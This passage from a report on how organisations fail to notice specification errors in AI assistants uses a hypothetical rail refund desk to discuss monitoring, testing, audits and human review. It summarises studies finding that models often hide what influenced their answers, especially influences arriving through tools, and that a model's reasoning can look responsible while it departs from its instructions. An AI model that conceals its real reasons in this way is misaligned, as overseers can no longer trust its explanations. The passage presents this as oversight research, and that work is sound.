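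Ordinary compounding explains most of the loss in these figures, so they don't require a new law of disorder. If each extra step preserved 87.4% of what reached it, about 30% would remain after ten steps. Liu also wrongly rules out implementation bugs as the cause of failures that recur under identical conditions, since bugs recur that way too. The paper has a single author, who works for a technology company and proposes his own remedy. It is weak evidence that silent failure is inevitable and a weak basis for estimating how often it happens.

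Liu more usefully observes that the component that failed always reported that it was working. This fits Anthropic's account, in which Claude Code carried on with its tasks after losing its earlier reasoning. The rail company should therefore check outcomes against records that the assistant doesn't write. For example, a nightly program could compare every message that promises a credit with the payments that left the company. It would find any passenger who was told "I've issued £40" but received nothing.

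*LumiMAS* proposes a more general alarm for systems with several agents. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a model and every use of a tool. A separate model learns to reconstruct the logs of normal runs, and the alarm flags any run whose logs the model reconstructs badly. Two more agents then suggest what kind of fault occurred and where it began.

This alarm could catch an agent that repeats itself or uses far more steps than usual. It is less suited to catching specification errors. If the disability exception has been missing since launch, the alarm's baseline for normal behaviour already includes wrong refusals. The paper also acknowledges that its design doesn't focus on failures to verify results.

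### Finding a fault in 2% of conversations

Many companies would review a random sample of conversations each month. Suppose a clerk at the rail company reads 300, of which about six are exceptions. If the failure rate among exceptions rises from 5% to 25%, the expected number of failures in the sample rises only from 0.3 to 1.5. If the assistant also gets 1% of ordinary claims wrong, the clerk would find four or five errors in total instead of about three, which looks like normal variation.

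| Monthly review | Clerk's time | Failed exceptions expected at 5% | At 25% | Alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 random conversations | 15 hours | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 or more | 4% | 44% |
| 100 exceptions | 5 hours | 5 | 25 | 11 or more | 1% | Over 99.9% |

Reviewing the exceptions takes a third of the time and is almost certain to find the problem. The company can also spread the review over the month. A clerk who reads 25 exceptions a week and raises an alarm at five failures has a 79% chance of catching the rise in the first week and a 95% chance within two. If the failure rate stayed at the original 5%, the clerk would raise a false alarm less than once in two years.

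But the company has to find the exceptions without relying on the assistant. If the assistant labels its own conversations and stops recognising disability claims, it won't label those claims. The sample will contain only the exceptions it recognised, and the results may even improve. The company could instead select late claims that the assistant refused, journeys on lines that were closed according to the service record, and bookings with passenger assistance. It should still read some random conversations, because it can't target a kind of request that nobody has thought of.

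### A monitoring routine for the refund desk

#### What to log

Besides the retrieved passages and the messages between agents, the company needs to save the versions of the model and prompt, the assistant's tool requests and their results, and the final decision. It should also link any later complaint to the conversation. A clerk can then tell whether failures began with a new prompt, an old document or a vendor update. Some conversations mention medical conditions, so the company should decide before launch who may read them and how long to keep them. Otherwise its privacy rules may get in the way of an investigation, as Anthropic's did.

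#### Regression tests

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after a change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The company should run one after every change to the model, prompt, documents or tools, including changes that seem trivial. It should also run one weekly, since the vendor may change something without saying so.

The total score doesn't show which cases a change has broken. Suppose the assistant gets 10 of 200 exceptions wrong before a change and 12 wrong after it. The change could have fixed seven old errors and introduced nine new ones, and all nine might be disability claims. A clerk should repeat each newly failed case a few times to rule out random variation, then read every newly wrong answer. The company should add each failure it finds in live use to the test set, and update the agreed answers whenever a policy changes.

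Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will also release riskier changes gradually and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Having staff use the public version would cost the rail company almost nothing. Clerks who try the assistant through a special staff version won't see the faults that passengers see.

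#### Complaints

If one in ten wrongly treated exception passengers complains, the rise from 50 failures a month to 250 produces 25 complaints instead of five. The increase is clear if staff record what each complaint is about, but they could easily miss it in a total of several hundred. Complaints also arrive late. Passengers who find typing difficult may never complain, and passengers who receive too much money won't. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute, because the GPT-4o update did well with the users who tried it.

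#### When to go back

The company should agree on its triggers before launch and name someone with the authority to act on them at a weekend.

| Signal | Action |
| --- | --- |
| A regression test produces an outcome on the unacceptable list | Don't release the change, or reverse it if it is already live |
| Five or more failures among 25 exceptions | Send exception claims to clerks that day and look for recent changes |
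| Any customer receives more than £50 | Stop automatic payments, because the limit in the software has failed |
| Exception complaints double for two weeks | Review 100 exceptions |
| A statistical test shows a persistent change in the model | Rerun the regression tests |

The company can restore an old prompt or document itself if it kept a copy. It can return to an old model only if the vendor still offers it, so the plan also needs to cover working without the assistant. At £4 a conversation, having clerks handle all 1,000 exception claims would cost about £4,000 a month.

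Restoring the old version doesn't correct decisions the assistant has already made. If the fault lasted two weeks, the faulty version handled about 500 exception claims and probably got 125 of them wrong. If the company records which version handled each conversation, a clerk can find those claims and recheck them in about 25 hours. Without that record, the company would have to wait for passengers to complain.

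## Why the organisation does not notice

A wrong refusal rule can stay in place for months even if everybody at the rail company does their job. The usual explanation is that a language model is a black box, meaning people can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Kaltenpoth and Müller, for example, write that misspecification during adoption often goes "unnoticed by the principal due to the LLM's black-box nature".

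### The argument from opacity

The argument has three premises.

1. The adopter can't inspect the model. Kaltenpoth and Müller point to the structure of the network and the vast amount of text it learned from.
2. Without inspection, the adopter can't know how the model will behave.
3. An adopter that doesn't know how the model will behave won't notice errors in its own specification.

The first premise is largely true. Even a company that downloads an open model gets a file of billions of numbers, and it can't learn how the model handles a late claim by reading them.

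A company can learn how a model behaves by trying it, so the second premise is too strong. Park measured how firmly two closed commercial models held to their recommendations from their answers alone. Kaltenpoth and Müller recommend that adopters run their own tests. Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, so a full understanding of the network would still be more useful. The bigger limit is that a test needs an expected answer, and a tester who works from the same notes as the prompt's author will expect the same wrong answer. An assistant that refuses every late claim from a disabled passenger can then score 100%, and the company won't notice the error even though it knows how the model behaves.

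That example also counts against the third premise, that not knowing the model means not knowing the specification. The rail company wrote most of the specification itself. Its prompt is in plain English, and anyone there can ask to see the refund table or the list of permissions.

Kaltenpoth and Müller state the argument without testing it. Their example of the lawyers who cited invented cases doesn't fit it well, because the lawyers could have looked the cases up without knowing anything about neural networks.

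### Secrecy, lack of skill and intrinsic difficulty

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a firm protects its methods from competitors. The second is lack of skill, since most people can't read code. The third is intrinsic difficulty, because a trained system combines so many learned quantities, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access struggles to follow it.

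| Kind of opacity | At the refund desk | What helps | What doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | The vendor's hidden instructions discourage handing passengers to staff | Contract terms, a confidential audit | Training the company's staff |
| Lack of skill | The head of customer service can't read the code that enforces the cap | Training, or a developer who explains the code using real claims | More disclosure from the vendor |
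| Intrinsic difficulty | Nobody can tell from the network why it paid one claim and refused a similar one | Testing behaviour, moving the rule into ordinary code | Disclosure or basic training |

A company that calls all of this "the black box" may choose the wrong remedy. It might, for example, buy a tool marketed as explaining the model's decisions when it only needed to ask the vendor for a copy of the model's instructions.

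### Faults that show only now and then

Language models make missing rules harder to notice mostly because they often fill the gaps sensibly, rather than because they are opaque. A missing rule therefore causes an error only some of the time.

Suppose 100 passengers a month claim late because of a disability. An online form without the exception refuses all 100. If one in ten complains, the company gets ten complaints a month about the same rule. The assistant's instructions have the same gap, but it accepts 80 of the claims and refuses 20, which leads to two complaints a month. If a manager investigates by trying three such claims herself, there is a 51% chance that all three will succeed. She may then reasonably conclude that the passengers who complained had left something out.

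The assistant's wrong answers also read as well as its right ones. A supervisor learns to notice when a new clerk is unsure of a rule, because the clerk may write "I think" or leave a box empty. The assistant's wrong refusals give no such sign, because they are as polite and well organised as its correct ones.

Training may make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises a model's work to look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. The paper is about AI-generated research and does not measure the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors accept wrong advice more readily, but found no study that tested this directly.

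### Asking the model for its reasons

An organisation that cannot see why the assistant refused a claim can ask it. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought. This text is useful for oversight only if it mentions what actually influenced the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

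*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that it changed, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by hint: models mentioned an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

These rates are higher than the 2025 ones, but this doesn't show that newer models are more candid. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same answers with a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, so any single figure is rough.

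Most people at the rail company would see only the assistant's final answer, which is less informative than its reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

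#### Influences that arrive through a tool

The refund assistant gets much of its information from booking records and other tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether getting information from tools makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, then asked for a view on a related question. The information came from either the user's message or a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

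All 15 models were less likely to say they were tailoring the answer when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and also when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

Gema and colleagues calculate how often tailoring goes unstated as

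unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so).

If half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of those mention it, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow it without mentioning it. At the refund desk, a note in the booking record that a passenger "complains a lot" could influence a decision even if the reasoning mentions only the delay.

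The experiment used opinion questions, with language models as judges, so the percentages won't carry over to refunds. A second judge's ratings agreed substantially but not perfectly with the first's. They gave higher disclosure rates for every model but reproduced the main findings.

#### What the reasons are still good for

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and searching the text for particular words can mislead, though its experiments used small models. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hint. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful but still produced some unfaithful reasoning. Together, these findings suggest that a model's stated reasons can indicate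 where to look for a fault but can't show that there isn't one.

A model's reasoning can also look responsible while the model does a different task from the one it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of the Claude Sonnet reasoning texts it classified, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. According to the study, a reader can't recognise the substitution without seeing the original instruction.

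Even a faithful explanation may not reveal that a rule is missing. The assistant might say, "I refused because the claim arrived after 35 days and the limit is 28." That is true and complete, but only a reader who already knows about the disability exception will see a problem.

### Reviewers who rely on the system too much

The company could have a clerk approve each refusal before it goes out, but the clerk may still miss wrong ones. People tend to accept automated suggestions even when other information contradicts them, which is called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Correcting the assistant also takes extra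 effort when a refund screen has a one-click "approve" button but requires a long form to overrule it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

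In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. What happened next depended heavily on the sources.

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the correct answer | Changed to a wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None supported the system's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 |

The numbers are small, and nobody randomised which answers seemed well supported. Harder questions might both confuse physicians and make a wrong source look relevant. The result is still a concern for the refund desk, because an outdated policy page can make a wrong answer look well supported. If the assistant refuses a refund for a 40-minute delay and cites the old page with the 60-minute threshold, the clerk can click on the link and find the threshold it described.

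Early good results can add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. But many organisations begin with a pilot on easy cases, which gives staff a similar run of correct answers.

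Explanations don't seem to reliably prevent users from being misled by a model's errors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised study that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise reports that showing physicians a model's reasoning didn't reduce the influence of its biased answers, although the paper's estimates are too imprecise to establish how large that influence was.

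### Reviewers who did catch errors

Over-reliance isn't inevitable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system for lung pathology in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations (0.6%). Just 12 (0.2%) met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

That rate isn't directly comparable with the 65% of well-supported wrong answers that misled Chanda and colleagues' physicians, because it is a share of all observations, including the many in which the system may have been right. On the same basis, wrong advice led physicians to abandon a correct answer in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, which is still about ten times the pathology rate. The pathology system also wasn't a language model, so specialists may have found its errors easier to recognise.

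Expertise probably helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised study of breast imaging, found that more training strongly protected doctors against automation bias. The size of this effect needs confirming in larger groups, according to the study. In the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists also did better than the others, though wrong suggestions still often misled them.

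Looking at the right evidence may matter more. In an experiment on checking business briefs drafted by a model, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that over-trust in the drafter reduced checking, and that a wrong figure then reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Across the experiment, reviewers checked a line that showed the figure was wrong in 20 reviews, and corrected the figure in all 20. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which the reviewer had not looked at such a line. This is better evidence about where to look than about how often refund clerks would miss something.

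A missing rule is harder to catch than a wrong figure, probably because there is nothing to check it against. A clerk can compare a delay with the service record, but the company has no record of an exception that nobody wrote down. An experienced clerk will remember the exception, while a temporary worker who started last week will check the refusal carefully against the manual and approve it.

### Misjudged benefits

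A company that believes its assistant is saving time has less reason to look for faults, and people can misjudge the time saved even when they do the work themselves. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The developers expected the tools to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed.

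The slowdown finding is out of date. In an early 2026 follow-up, METR thought newer tools were probably speeding developers up, but it couldn't measure the effect reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The gap between what developers believed and what the first trial measured is more relevant here. If refund clerks say the assistant saves them an hour a day, that is weak evidence until someone times the work, including conversations with passengers who come back after a wrong answer.

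### Staff who conceal their use of AI

Some AI use in an organisation may not appear in its records. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) calls undisclosed use at work "shadow adoption". In the study, two junior analysts wrote four research briefs without AI and then revised them with ChatGPT 3.5. Ninety-two managers at a consulting firm each assessed both versions of at least one brief.

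Managers who weren't told how the analysts had produced the briefs couldn't tell which ones involved AI. They suspected AI in 78% of the assisted briefs and 73% of the unassisted ones, and they rated the assisted briefs higher for quality. When the researchers disclosed the use of AI, managers estimated that the assisted version had taken roughly a quarter less time than the unassisted one. It had actually taken longer, because the analysts built it on the unassisted version. An analyst who wants credit for effort therefore has a reason not to disclose using AI.

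The study covers one firm and an old model, and it doesn't show how common concealment is. But even a little concealment could undermine the checks at the refund desk. The clerk check depends on two people interpreting the specification independently. If both paste the claim into the same chatbot, their agreement shows only that the chatbot is consistent. The company might then rewrite a clear rule, or keep a bad one, because it mistook a model's interpretation for a person's.

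### Split responsibility and reasons not to look

Even honest and careful staff may not notice the error, because no one person knows both the rule and the prompt. The developer knows what the prompt contains but not what the clerks do after a line closure, and the clerks who know the rule have never seen the prompt. The head of customer service sees the closure rate, the finance director sees the total paid in credits, and the vendor sees that its service is running.

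Park also notes that managers remain responsible for decisions even though the vendor has limited what the model will recommend, so they are accountable for decisions they do not fully control. Park draws on older research on organisations, according to which decisions often fail because people do not notice or escalate a problem, rather than because they analyse it badly. Another strand of that research distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information. A manager who signs off on 200 refusals drafted by the assistant has the formal authority, but the assistant has selected the facts she sees.

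Too much work has a similar effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more cases than they can handle, institutions continue to approve and report cases at the usual rate, but with little real review. The paper offers no measurements, but simple arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose one clerk has to approve 400 refusals a day. At three minutes each, this would take 20 hours. If she finishes in seven hours, she has spent about a minute on each, but the daily report still shows 400 reviewed refusals.

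Averages then make the result look good. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 37 of the 46 physicians improved with the system and only one got worse. A hospital that looked only at those results would see a clear success and miss that the physicians had changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Similarly, good results on ordinary claims at the refund desk can hide a failure on exceptions.

Some managers also benefit if nobody audits the assistant. Suppose it wrongly refuses 250 claims a month, worth £30 each on average. If none of those passengers comes back, the company keeps £7,500 a month, and the conversations count as closed without staff. An audit would take clerks' time and could only make both figures worse. Without being dishonest, the head of customer service can keep giving the audit a lower priority than whatever is urgent that week. At Commonwealth Bank, the public challenge to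 the claim about call volumes came from the union, whose members had jobs to lose.

An employer can also benefit legally from not knowing who uses a language model. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues cite a January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg Labour Court on employees who used ChatGPT through personal accounts. The court held that the employer wasn't monitoring its staff as long as it didn't know who was using the tool, when or how much. An employer in that position might hesitate to start keeping records.

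These incentives are well known from other kinds of work, but the claim that they delay finding faults in language model systems is mostly inference, because managers who avoid an audit rarely leave evidence of why.

### Would a transparent system have been caught?

One way to judge how far opacity explains why the error goes unnoticed is to imagine the company replacing its assistant with an online form whose complete rules fit on one page. One line reads, "Refuse claims made more than 28 days after the journey," and the disability exception is still missing.

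The developer compares the page with the manual and finds that they match. The finance director checks the cap. The lawyer might ask about disability, depending on her experience. An experienced clerk would probably notice the missing exception at once if anyone showed her the page, but she could have noticed it just as easily in the assistant's prompt.

Air Canada could have found the contradiction in its advice on bereavement fares by reading its own website, without understanding how the chatbot worked.

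Other faults would come out differently.

| Fault | Would full transparency have revealed it? |
| --- | --- |
| Missing disability exception | Only to a reader who knew the exception |
| Closure rate as the measure of success | No, because the company chose it openly |
| Old 60-minute threshold in the documents | The company could already have found it by searching its own pages |
| Vendor's hidden instruction to avoid handovers | Yes, because secrecy was the obstacle |
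| Vendor update that changes an unstated habit | Partly; the company would know about the update but might not foresee its effect |
| Model that sometimes ignores a clear rule | Probably, if people could really follow the network's workings |

Opacity explains a good deal about non-compliance and faults on the vendor's side, but much less about the errors that organisations put into their own specifications. Kaltenpoth and Müller apply it to those errors.

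The company would still probably notice the missing exception sooner with the form than with the assistant. The form refuses all 100 late claims from disabled passengers, and the ten complaints a month that result are harder to dismiss than the assistant's two. This is because the form fails every time, not because people can read its rules. An unreadable program that refused all 100 claims would cause the same ten complaints.

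## Oversight practices proposed to catch errors early

An experienced clerk who read the rail company's refund rules would probably notice that the disability exception was missing. For this to help, someone has to show her the rules, and someone has to be able to delay the project if she objects. Most proposals for overseeing AI systems describe documents and procedures, but these catch an error only if a person reads the evidence and changes a decision because of it.

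### Who may stop the project

A decision gate is a point that a project can't pass until a named person has examined specified evidence and agreed. For each gate, the rail company has to settle who decides, what written evidence they need and who checks the decision.

The head of customer service shouldn't decide alone whether to launch, because her bonus partly depends on reducing staffed conversations. The finance director isn't ideal either, since a wrong refusal saves money. An internal auditor who reports to the board has less reason to favour either result. The auditor needs to be able to postpone Monday's launch without risking her job, but she doesn't need to understand neural networks.

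The evidence should consist of test results, because an auditor can't judge the testing from a slide that reads "testing complete". With a list of 100 exception claims, including the six that the assistant got wrong, she can check whether all six involved disabled passengers.

The company also needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides. If the project goes ahead whenever the auditor is on holiday, it can pass the gate without review. Early gates are especially valuable because stopping to fix a mistake takes more work later. Correcting a rule before anyone writes the prompt might take ten minutes, while correcting it after two weeks of live use could mean rechecking 500 claims.

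### A requirements record with an owner for each item

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends borrowing traceability from aerospace, which means being able to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. One entry for the refund desk could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement | A clerk must see a late claim before refusal if a disability may explain the delay |
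| Source | Interview with two refund clerks |
| Owner | Senior refund clerk |
| Where it applies | System prompt; block in the refund software |
| Tests | 20 late claims, half of which mention the disability only indirectly |
| Last confirmed | Date and initials |

The company can use the record to find requirements that have no test. The developer can also use it to look up who owns the prompt line "Refuse claims made more than 28 days after the journey" and ask that person about exceptions. Asking the owner is more likely to reveal a missing rule than looking for untested requirements.

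There is some evidence that traceability helps in ordinary software. In a 2015 experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, 71 people did maintenance tasks with and without links between requirements and code. With the links, they worked about 24% faster and produced about 50% more correct solutions. No similar test on language model prompts has turned up. A traceability record can't contain a rule that nobody mentioned, and it goes out of date unless the owners keep confirming their entries. At five minutes each, confirming 25 requirements takes about two hours.

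### Impact assessment

An impact assessment examines who could be harmed and how badly, preferably before development begins. Raji and colleagues want people from outside the development team to take part, including independent experts and marginalised groups, because developers can't always recognise their own assumptions. The rail company could ask a disability charity how refund claims go wrong for its members. That question doesn't depend on the company's manual, so the answers can reveal rules the manual omits.

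Raji and colleagues also recommend failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists possible failures and ranks them. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. The figures below are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product of all three |
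| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying £40 on an invalid claim | 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| Refusing a valid late claim from a disabled passenger | 8 | 3 | 24 | 9 | 216 |

The products are only a rough guide, since a score of 8 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a 4. But the last score matters for specification errors, which are often hard to see. The risk chart that Raji and colleagues propose combines only likelihood and severity, so it would rank these two failures equally. They also estimate likelihood partly from adversarial tests, which might never include a late claim from a disabled passenger.

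When Raji and colleagues published the framework, they knew of nobody who had used this analysis on the ethical risks of large AI systems in production. No later measurement was found of how many specification errors impact assessments catch.

### Internal audit through the life of the system

Raji and colleagues' full proposal is an internal audit in five stages, known as SMACTR.

| Stage | What the auditors do | At the refund desk |
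| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Review the purpose, the intended uses and the likely harms | Ask why closure rate is the target |
| Mapping | Identify the people involved and interview them | Talk to the clerks, the developer and the vendor |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that the project should have produced | Find the prompt history and the test results |
| Testing | Probe the highest risks | Try late claims and closed lines |
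| Reflection | Compare results with aims, then agree on repairs or recommend stopping | Fix the deadline rule before launch |

The interviews are probably the most useful part for finding misspecification. Raji and colleagues cite research on accidents in which every local decision made sense in its own context but the decisions interacted badly. This describes the refund desk well, where the developer copied the manual correctly and the clerks sensibly departed from it. An auditor who spoke to the developer and the clerks could discover the conflict in a morning.

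If a document is missing at the collection stage, the auditors may write it themselves or have the team write it afterwards. A reconstructed document can help whoever maintains the system later, but it isn't evidence that anyone considered the questions it covers at the time, so the company should date it to when it was written.

Raji and colleagues call their audit procedure "validated", but they illustrate it with two invented projects: a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. They say the audit might lead the company to stall or cancel the second project, but an invented example can't show whether real auditors would have the power to do that to a paying client's project. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

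Ma and colleagues made one of the few measurements of how many errors an audit finds, though their auditors were language models. They gave each model records of 100 simulated workflows, 44 of which contained a planted failure, such as several agents together exceeding a shared credit cap. Using the same procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged all 44, Kimi K2.6 flagged 41, and Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged 18.

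When reporting rules required GPT-5.6 Sol to cite specific steps in the record, 80 of its 81 findings had citations that led to real steps, compared with 42 of 87 when it wrote a free-form report. It flagged about as many planted failures without the rules (43) as with them, so the rules mainly made its findings easier for someone else to check.

These results don't show that an AI auditor would have found the missing disability exception, because the auditors had the simulated company's policies and could compare what happened with a written rule. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported problems in 33 of the 56 records with no planted failure. Some of those problems may have been real, but a person would have to check all 33 records to find out.

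### Audits of the vendor, the model and the application

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose three layers of outside audits, because no single audit can cover everything from a vendor's management to a passenger's refund.

| Layer | What auditors examine | Access they need | Refund fault it might find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | The vendor's procedures, incentives and responsibilities | Staff and internal documents | No process for warning customers about updates |
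| Model | Abilities, robustness, security, truthfulness and training data | The model and its data, much as the developer has | Poor handling of unusual phrasing |
| Application | The product's purpose and its effects on people | Usually only inputs, outputs and public documents | Wrong refusals for disabled passengers |

Auditors at each layer are meant to use findings from the others. For example, if a model audit finds that the model misreads dates, an application auditor can check whether the refund software compensates for the error.

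The rail company can't carry out the first two audits, but it can commission the third, an application audit, which has two parts. In a functionality audit, auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal and within the uses that the model's vendor intended. In an impact audit, they ignore the intended purpose and design and look only at how the product affects different groups of people. An impact audit is useful for finding misspecification because the auditors don't start from the company's own rules. If they compare refusals of late claims from passengers with and without booked assistance, they may find a problem even though the prompt, the manual and the tests all agree.

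Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits for the companies that build applications, but judged them too hard to carry out because there are so many of these companies. They also recommend using application audits selectively. Both choices are understandable, but under this scheme nobody has to ask how the rail company chose its target or whom it interviewed, which is where most of its errors arise.

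#### What independence adds

Mökander and colleagues want auditors at every layer to be independent, partly because confirmation bias can keep a company's own quality experts from recognising a serious flaw. They also want vendors to cooperate closely with auditors, though they accept that this raises doubts about the auditors' independence.

The paper proposes the three layers but doesn't test them. It describes a case from image recognition in which outside researchers found that commercial systems for classifying gender were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The vendors quickly improved their systems after the findings were published. Outsiders can therefore find errors that vendors have missed or neglected, at least when they test the right groups, and publishing the findings can push vendors to fix them. A confidential report to the head of customer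 service would put much less pressure on the vendor.

Certificates are weaker evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often rely on security certifications such as SOC 2, or on ISO standards, as signs of sound basic practice. No comparable certification existed for other qualities the agencies cared about, such as bias or suitability for a particular job. The Singapore assurance pilot doesn't fill this gap, because its organisers chose not to collect the test results.

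### Incident reporting

Suppose two disabled passengers complain in the same month that the assistant wrongly refused their late claims. Two clerks each handle one complaint, apologise and pay, but neither reports the error, so the prompt stays the same.

An incident log would let somebody see that the two refusals had the same cause. The form can be short, with fields for the conversation number, what the assistant did and what it should have done. One person then has to apply the clerk check, decide whether the specification or the model was at fault, and tell the clerk what changed. If clerks don't hear what changed, staff will probably stop filling in the form.

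Clerks should also report near misses, such as a wrong refusal they caught before the passenger saw it. Aviation has long collected such reports. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots and others can describe mistakes with some protection from penalties. Like a pilot who fears a penalty, a clerk who expects blame for approving a wrong refusal has a reason to stay quiet.

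OpenAI and Anthropic both learned of problems from users, which is indirect evidence that reports reveal faults that tests miss. No study found so far measures how many specification errors an adopter's own incident log catches.

### Human review and the problem of formalities

People can complete any of these practices without finding errors. Kuehnert and colleagues give some evidence of this. The GovAI Coalition reviewed vendors' FactSheets mainly for completeness, not for accuracy or technical quality. When asked about responsible AI, many vendors left fields blank, supplied broken links or wrote that their governance process was still in progress. One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through a "mandatory human review process". Without asking what the reviewers do, an organisation cannot tell whether they work carefully or approve everything without checking.

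Raji and colleagues suggest avoiding yes-or-no questions on forms. Someone who has tested no late claims can easily tick "yes" to "Have you tested late claims?", but would find it much harder to respond to "Describe the last three late claims that the assistant got wrong."

Reviewers tend to accept plausible suggestions, so improving the review form is not enough. At the refund desk, a clerk should decide at least some claims before she sees the assistant's answer. Overruling the answer should take no more clicks than approving it. Her decision should be final for that passenger, and she should be able to send all similar claims to staff while someone investigates.

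#### Seeded errors

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to put known errors in her queue. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The rail company could mix 20 invented claims, each wrongly refused, into a clerk's monthly work and mark them in the software so that they never reach a passenger.

Suppose she catches 12 of the 20, or 60%, and also finds 30 real errors. If real and seeded errors are equally hard to spot, the estimated number of real errors is

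30 / 0.60 = 50,

so about 20 got past her. With only 20 seeds, the estimate is rough. Her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real errors between 37 and 83. That is still better than assuming she found them all.

The seeds need to resemble real faults. If they are all wrong dates, a high score doesn't show that the clerk would notice a missing exception. Some should break rules that aren't in the manual, which would also show the company whether a temporary worker knows those rules. Clerks should know that the company uses seeds, and the results shouldn't affect their pay, or they may look for seeds instead of reading claims.

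Even without seeded errors, the company can get some evidence of whether a clerk is missing mistakes. If 3% of refusals are wrong, the chance that a batch of 200 contains no errors is only about 0.2%. A clerk who has reviewed 200 refusals and overruled none is therefore probably missing some errors, unless the assistant makes far fewer than the company thinks.

#### Time budgets

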